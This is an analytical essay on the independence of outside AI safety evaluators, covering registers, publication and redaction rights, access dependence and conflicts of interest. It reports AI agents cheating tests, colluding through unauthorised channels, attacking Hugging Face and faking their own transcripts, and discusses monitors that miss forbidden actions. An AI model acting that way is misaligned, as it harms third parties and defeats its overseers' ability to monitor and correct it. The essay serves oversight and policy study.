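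The entry should also record how the evaluator will treat refusals, crashes and cheating. METR had sound reasons for excluding the successes that GPT-5.4 achieved through shortcuts, but outsiders could trust such a decision more easily if the rule were written down beforehand. The register should list any power the developer has to stop the test, or to block or edit the report. After a deadline, it would show the results or the reason there were none.

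Developers and evaluators would want to keep some of this secret, and drug research shows why it matters what they hide. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*, sponsors had redacted the trial protocols that Peter Gøtzsche and his colleagues obtained from Danish research ethics committees, most heavily in the sections on how the trial would define its outcomes, detect side effects and give the sponsor access to early data. Readers most need those sections to check a published paper. An AI register could reasonably hide the test questions, because publishing them might help someone build a weapon or let developers train models on the answers, but the main measure and the danger threshold should stay public. In place of the questions, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would later prove that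 it hadn't changed them.

The pace of model releases would be a bigger problem. A drug trial can take years, so a few weeks spent on a protocol make little difference, but SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator could file its standard method once and add a short entry for each new model, though it would often have to revise the method as models improved. Some of the most valuable findings also come from following up unexpected outputs, and nobody can register that work beforehand. Evaluators could still do it if they labelled it exploratory.

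Deciding what counts as one evaluation is also harder. A developer may produce many versions of a model in the weeks before release. Suppose ten versions are equally dangerous, and each independently has a 20% chance of scoring below the danger threshold by luck. The probability that at least one version passes is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer could release that version with an accurate report of the test it passed. The register would need to include every version tested, whether by the developer or by outsiders. Otherwise a company could run its riskiest tests in-house and register only the ones it expected to go well.

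Entries could also reveal that a company had an unreleased model. The register could keep them sealed until launch, but it would also need a fixed date for opening them, because some models are never released. Even then, the results might arrive too late to affect the release. A drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision before it can sell a new drug, and the FDA already has the full list of trials when it decides. Where no law requires outside evaluation, an AI developer can release a model before finishing its registered tests.

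## Who decides what an AI evaluator may publish

A public register could show that an evaluation was missing, but it wouldn't give the evaluator the right to publish it. That right depends on the evaluator's contract with the developer, and developers have often kept the final decision on publication.

### Early testing and the GPT-5 report

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, under non-disclosure agreements. AI Lab Watch, a blog about developers' safety practices, reported in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, and that other evaluators had little either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. With so little outside testing, few people had reason to ask who controlled the evaluators' reports.

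METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with a note about its independence. OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the work, and METR needed the company's approval to publish. Lucas Sato of METR later told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given the company six days before publication. He said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

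METR wrote in a similar note to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the text. Lawyers would normally check for confidential information, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation, which makes it less likely that the review was for confidentiality alone.

METR (2026) explained the arrangement more fully in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not interfere with the conclusions, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's main conclusion was that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold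 for AI self-improvement, which gave OpenAI little reason to block it. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have kept to the informal understanding if the result had been worse.

### One finding under six kinds of clause

A single example makes it easier to compare how different contracts affect what an evaluator may publish. Suppose an evaluator works inside a company that uses monitoring software to catch forbidden actions by its AI agents. The evaluator stages 40 such actions, and the software misses 12. An engineer then mentions that managers have known about the weakness for three months. The evaluator drafts a sentence reporting both facts. All the evidence is inside the company, so other researchers can't discover the problem themselves.

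An approval right allows the developer to block the whole report. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluators' own work with them as confidential. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so a long delay could block publication as effectively as a refusal. If the developer in the example withheld approval, readers might see nothing, or only a line in a system card stating that outsiders had tested the monitor. They couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found no problems, was still working or had lost a dispute with the developer over publication.

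A comment period gives the developer time to read a draft and object to it, while the evaluator decides what to change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers see each report before publication and that evaluators keep editorial control. This can prevent mistakes. For example, the developer might show that a separate system would have stopped five of the 12 actions described in the draft, and the evaluator could then make the report more accurate. Readers would still learn about the weakness, but they might not know that the first draft had described it more harshly.

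Evaluators can reduce that problem by disclosing what changed. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR published both counts and explained that Anthropic had revised the risk report to address many of the objections. A reader who saw only the final count might have thought Anthropic's first draft was better than it was.

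A redaction right lets the developer remove certain kinds of information without blocking the report, so its effect depends on which kinds the contract names. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redacting METR's reports on Anthropic. Under such a list, the developer could not remove a monitor's test score of 12 misses in 40. If it could remove anything non-public, readers might get only "The monitor has weaknesses", which could also describe a monitor that misses one action in a thousand.

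Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI falls between these two. Under the terms quoted by TheZvi, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule would be hard to enforce in a dispute. Most unfavourable evidence from inside a company is also confidential, so OpenAI could have both a legitimate and a self-serving reason for the same request.

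An evaluator's right to disclose a redaction matters almost as much as the limits on what the developer can redact. Without that right, the developer can remove the monitor's failure rate and leave a report that looks complete. If the evaluator can write something like "The developer removed the figures behind this conclusion, and we think readers need them," readers still won't know the failure rate, but they can press the developer for it.

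METR and Redwood Research did not have the right to decide what to publish when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

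Under an attestation clause, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. In the example, confirmation would turn the engineer's remark into an official statement, which would carry more weight than an anonymous quotation. If the developer refused to confirm the date managers learned of the weakness, the evaluator could report the refusal, provided that its contract allowed this, as Apollo's does. The evaluator could also look for an old email or bug report that proved the date.

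This clause protects a company from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. But a request for confirmation also reveals to the company what someone has been saying, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who, so the engineer might say less next time.

Evaluators also rely on company statements for facts they can't check. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR published a summary of this and other assurances and said it had not verified them. Anthropic answered a similar checklist in 2025, but METR could publish only the questions.

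One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ended most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure but protected trade secrets for as long as they remained secret. Under those terms, readers would learn about the 12 missed actions two years late, if at all. METR's list includes nine OpenAI models between August 2024 and June 2026, so a two-year-old finding would probably concern a system OpenAI had long since replaced. The excerpt also let researchers publish results from OpenAI's publicly released models, but that permission wouldn't cover an internal monitor.

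### The negotiations and Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

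Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

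OpenAI's answer may describe what it wanted in October, but it is inconsistent with some of its earlier agreements. In June, OpenAI had required approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluators who tested its monitoring that summer could not disclose redactions on their own. The sources who described the negotiations were anonymous, and one said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, since the company openly kept an approval right over new evaluators.

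A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced a three-tier system for evaluators. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have publication rights similar to the middle tier's, and their access is much like an employee's.

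SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and after the review Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. SecureBio's own policy doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings, but Anthropic can still keep a report from being published by refusing approval.

METR's six staff at Anthropic are in the highest tier. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR has no access to customer data, privileged information or model architecture, so much of what Anthropic most wants to protect should never appear in METR's drafts, which leaves fewer redactions to dispute.

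Starting new evaluators in a lower tier makes some sense, because a company can't know in advance how carefully they will handle its secrets. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so SecureBio is reviewing the risk report of a company that is also assessing it, and could worry that a harsh review would hurt its chances of better terms. An approval right is also most useful to a developer when the evaluator is new and has little public reputation to bargain with. When Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings.

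### OpenAI's four agreements

Under OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, all four of its assessors can publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR, but what they can investigate varies widely.

| Assessor | Length | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction and attestation |
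| METR | First phase covers one training run | Bad behaviour in the run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, except those about models used only inside OpenAI |
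| Goodfire | Runs alongside model training | What happens inside models as they learn | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed publication terms. It will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert human control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. Apollo couldn't draft a finding that depends on such information, so there would be no redaction to disclose.

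METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope.

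The restriction on Transluce could hide the most important results. Outsiders can test a public model after its release, though with less information than an embedded team, but they cannot test a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work on public models but fail on an internal one, it can tell the public only that they work on the public models.

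### Sam Altman's pledge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

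These limits on access also affect what the public can read. A contract can forbid the developer to suppress a finding, but an evaluator who never speaks to the engineer in the example won't learn that managers knew about the weakness. The report will omit this without anyone redacting it, and readers will see no sign that it is missing.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he had a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. Mikita Balesni, another of the fired researchers, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements to their access the week he left, long after Altman's promise should have settled the matter.

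TheZvi makes a different objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. But he calls the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them.

OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also pointed to the lack of agreed standards and told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

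The critics are right about the plain meaning of Altman's words, because an employee can normally use Slack and talk to colleagues. But the agreements improve on some earlier publication terms. In June, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on secret information. Under the November terms, Apollo can publish an unfavourable conclusion even if OpenAI removes the evidence for it, and can warn readers that the evidence is missing.

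### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

One way to discourage unnecessary redactions is to let an outsider read the hidden text and comment on it. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work and contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asked for a public opinion on them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four criteria:

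- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether the hidden information was material to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had removed details about how it trained its models and how they differed from earlier ones. METR considered these redactions reasonable, but asked the company to summarise some of the hidden information about differences between models because METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic then disclosed publicly that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had effectively used to train Claude Opus 4, but did not publish the estimate.

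METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR thought the stated reason should also mention the company's operational security. METR thought publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm.

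These criticisms are mild, and readers have to trust METR that the passages didn't deserve harsher ones. Still, Anthropic had to justify each redaction to someone who could read the hidden text. A company that expects such a review has less reason to label an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

The criteria do not cover information that Anthropic left out of its report. The company privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers. In them, Anthropic said that a published test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower. It also disclosed that an automated check for dangerous incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Neither fact was in Anthropic's report, even in its unredacted form,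 but METR included both in its review and marked where private answers had changed its opinion.

Anthropic requested no redactions in its February 2026 section on the risk that AI could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR nevertheless concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

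### The case for redaction

Evaluators generally accept that developers have real secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and most of METR's own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks. If evaluators could publish everything they saw, developers would show them less, and the public could learn less about the risks than it does from a redacted report.

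A company that spends heavily on a training method would lose much of its advantage if a competitor could read about it in a safety report. The risk is greater with embedded evaluators, who come across sensitive information by accident because they work in the company's office. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they take away and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. These measures protect secrets without changing the text of a report, although supervision might make employees less willing to speak frankly.

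Secrecy can also prevent harm. In the example of the monitor, the public has a strong interest in knowing that it missed 12 of 40 actions. Exact instructions for evading it would be more useful to hackers than to the public, and perhaps to a misbehaving AI agent that found the report online. The developer could reasonably let the evaluator publish the failure rate but ask it to leave out the method, at least until the weakness was fixed.

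Sometimes an evaluator cannot easily report a finding without revealing confidential information. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

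The contract for this study gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, according to a German version of METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Uncutnews.ch is a weak source, but TheZvi quotes METR making a similar admission that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions.

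Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is serious, because publishing evidence of a dangerous acceleration could add to it. But it also suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and readers who haven't seen the redacted text can't tell how much of it would help a competitor.

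McCandlish described the study as separate from METR's embedded work, so the study's broad redaction right may not reflect how the October terms will work. But the same difficulties could easily recur. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could test that judgement without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

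## Dependence on access when no money changes hands

METR refuses developers' money, so no developer can threaten to stop paying it. But much of METR's work depends on unreleased models and internal records, and a developer can decline to share them next time. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for such privileged access.

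Dependence on access can affect an evaluator's reports even if the evaluator cares only about safety. Suppose it expects next year's access to a developer to reveal four serious problems, and it thinks that publishing a minor but embarrassing criticism would raise its chance of losing that access from 10% to 30%. If it published, it would find 0.8 fewer serious problems on average (20% of four), so it might delete the criticism for the sake of safety. Each such decision could be sensible, but together they would make developers look better than the evaluator thinks they are, and readers couldn't detect this from a list of the evaluator's funders.

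### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR admitted to something similar in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The four developers in the study had given METR access to their internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models themselves. METR said its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process. It gave companies a "silent exit" option, set a high bar for contesting the companies' redactions and left out some unflattering claims.

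A silent exit lets a company withdraw without the public finding out. This option probably made joining less risky, but it could also hide bad results, much as drug companies hid failed trials. Readers know which four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth left. Because the bar for contesting redactions was high, METR may have accepted some it considered unnecessary, so the absence of a complaint doesn't show that it agreed with them. Claims that the evaluator itself leaves out are the hardest to judge, because they don't leave the visible gap that a company's redaction can.

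These concessions don't seem to have softened the main finding, that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the campaign group secureainow considers the project a good model for what Congress should require, partly because the companies had no approval rights over the final report. METR also chose to disclose the concessions, which few readers would have discovered otherwise.

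### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how their access changed over the following weeks.

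On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

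OpenAI planned a visit of two days but invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Main evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 280 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and the full message-board data late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with more time and answers from staff | A better account of the attack, but from transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity |
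| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search, some of which they already had | An account based on a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |

The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August but said they would publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could find the agents behind only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later repeated the check with a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing and invited the investigators back.

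On the third visit, they discovered that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of those examined. If OpenAI had published the earlier version, readers would have seen a warning about incomplete data but wouldn't have learned about the successful tampering. OpenAI deserves credit for providing evidence that made its own incident look worse, but it was not obliged to allow the visit or provide the evidence.

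The investigators still couldn't search OpenAI's records themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts. They could not have covered so much material in six days if OpenAI hadn't raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

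OpenAI commented on several drafts and could redact any non-public information. In response to its comments, Wijk and colleagues corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They wrote that METR relies on strong relationships with companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope".

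That assurance is credible but limited. A report can reach the same conclusions in alarming or reassuring language, and busy readers may remember the tone better than the details. Readers would need the earlier drafts to judge how much the tone changed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed only OpenAI, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

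The published report was still damaging. It revealed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found from the agents' recorded reasoning that many knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part to help other agents learn how to cheat the test. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, says the report laid the groundwork for a national panic about AI safety.

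### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who answer their questions and argue for giving them more access. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation, said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired him along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

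OpenAI had been looking for the source of a news report that its Astra model used a technique making its reasoning harder to monitor. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of leaking secrets to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

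OpenAI has publicly said that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They said the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private.

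The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI reasoning visible, but said he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

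Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and, she said, failed to remove it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, but did not say what the problem was.

None of this establishes whether OpenAI punished the three for their safety work. A company can have good evidence of a leak that it can't publish, and employees may not know everything its investigators found. But staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke have good reason to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but Wang predicted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers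 over Signal chats* that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three also worried, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the assessors it signed up in November. OpenAI controls which employees many of the assessors can speak to, and this may even help a little, because employees on an approved list may feel safer talking than those who have to guess whether they are allowed to. Korbak himself wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors.

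The dismissals have also drawn attention from Congress. In a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. An outside investigator would have wanted to know about those warnings, but OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed.

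### Account bans and the safe-harbour letter

Evaluators who test only public products also need a developer's permission, because the developer can close their accounts. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen from its image generator after he used it to produce images that closely resembled scenes from films. Many developers' terms of service prohibit trying to get round a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do.

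*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, asked developers to protect researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Developers would offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour, which would keep them from losing their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Developers already made similar legal promises to people who reported ordinary security flaws, but a promise not to sue does little to help researchers who have lost access to the system they are studying.

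Promises not to sue evaluators or close their accounts would not have helped METR at OpenAI, since a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back. The 2026 letter on embedded evaluation, which more than 200 researchers have signed, therefore asks for protection from retaliation as well as control of findings.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected employees of large AI developers who work on serious safety risks. It bans developers from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. But it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees can report to, so an employee who mentions a weakness to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the state's attorney general. The law also doesn't require developers to renew an evaluator's access.

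### Meta's election studies

Social media researchers have already tried to make research that relies on voluntary access more independent. In 2020, Meta (then called Facebook) worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what their papers said. Meta's employees handled the raw data to protect users' privacy.

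Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, because it was "independence by permission". Meta had decided to allow the project and knew far more about its own systems than the academics did. The academics could ask only for data they knew about, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them what else it had.

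Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI, but they could check how much was missing because they had almost all of the messages. They could take a sample and count how many of the authors appeared in their transcripts. An evaluator assessing a company's training methods or staff warnings may have nothing to compare the company's documents against, and could miss most of the evidence without realising it.

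### Ways to reduce the dependence

A developer and an evaluator can agree on access before either knows what the investigation will find. At OpenAI, such an agreement might have specified how to select the transcripts and how to test whether they were complete. If the investigators then traced fewer than, say, 80 of 100 random messages to an author, OpenAI would have had to supply more data and allow another visit. The last set of transcripts would have passed, since the investigators traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that had produced them. The agreement could also let investigators follow evidence outside the original dates. Developers would worry about an open-ended search of their secrets, so the agreement would need limits on cost and subject matter.

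Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to punish one of them quietly, because the others may notice and say so. A second team can also catch something the first overlooked or decided not to mention. But the teams may not stay separate. METR has since hired Greenblatt, so the three people who wrote the Hugging Face report now all belong to one organisation. Evaluators who all want to be invited back could also all soften their reports.

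Evaluators can also state the limits of their work, as METR and Redwood did. The Hugging Face report lists the questions its authors couldn't ask, the data they lacked and OpenAI's influence on the text. Stating these limits takes little effort and helps readers decide how much to trust the conclusions, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and news reports often leave them out.

A law could guarantee access, so that evaluators would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, neither of which Wijk and colleagues could do at OpenAI. The LessWrong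 commenter suggested making investigations compulsory for incidents above a preset severity threshold, and compared this to the work of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

The European Union has passed a law of this kind for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, academics can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from a very large platform, and the regulator can require the platform to provide it. The platform can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it doesn't choose the researchers.

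A legal right to enter would not guarantee an evaluator much help. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, many of whom they found forthcoming, and the company prepared new data at their request during a busy month. A developer that had to admit investigators might answer only the questions the law required, through its lawyers. To get the same help from an unwilling company, the law would also have to protect staff from dismissal and let investigators interview them privately.

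## Shares, former employers and donors

An evaluator with guaranteed access and full control of its reports could still assign staff who own shares in the developer, used to work there or hope to work there. The contract may not cover these conflicts, because they involve individual staff rather than the organization. Donors can also have conflicts if they have invested in a company that their donations help to evaluate.

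### Shares in developers

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, and people who leave often keep them. If a former employee with $2 million in a developer's shares joined an evaluator, a report that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost her $20,000. Few reports would have so large an effect, but the agents in Don Moore's experiments were strongly biased with only a few dollars at stake.

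Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose a less strict rule, under which lead auditors would hold no equity and other team members would disclose theirs. A specialist with old shares could then check part of the work, while the person responsible for the conclusions would have none. But lead auditors have to rely on specialists for things they can't check themselves, so some bias from the specialists' shares could still affect the report.

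The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has broader rules for its own staff. Its *Appendix F conflicts of interest policy* normally treats a close relative's financial interest as the staff member's own, and it also covers shares in a company's main competitors, customers and suppliers. The rule on competitors matters in AI because someone with OpenAI shares could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has this kind of tie as a company, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025.

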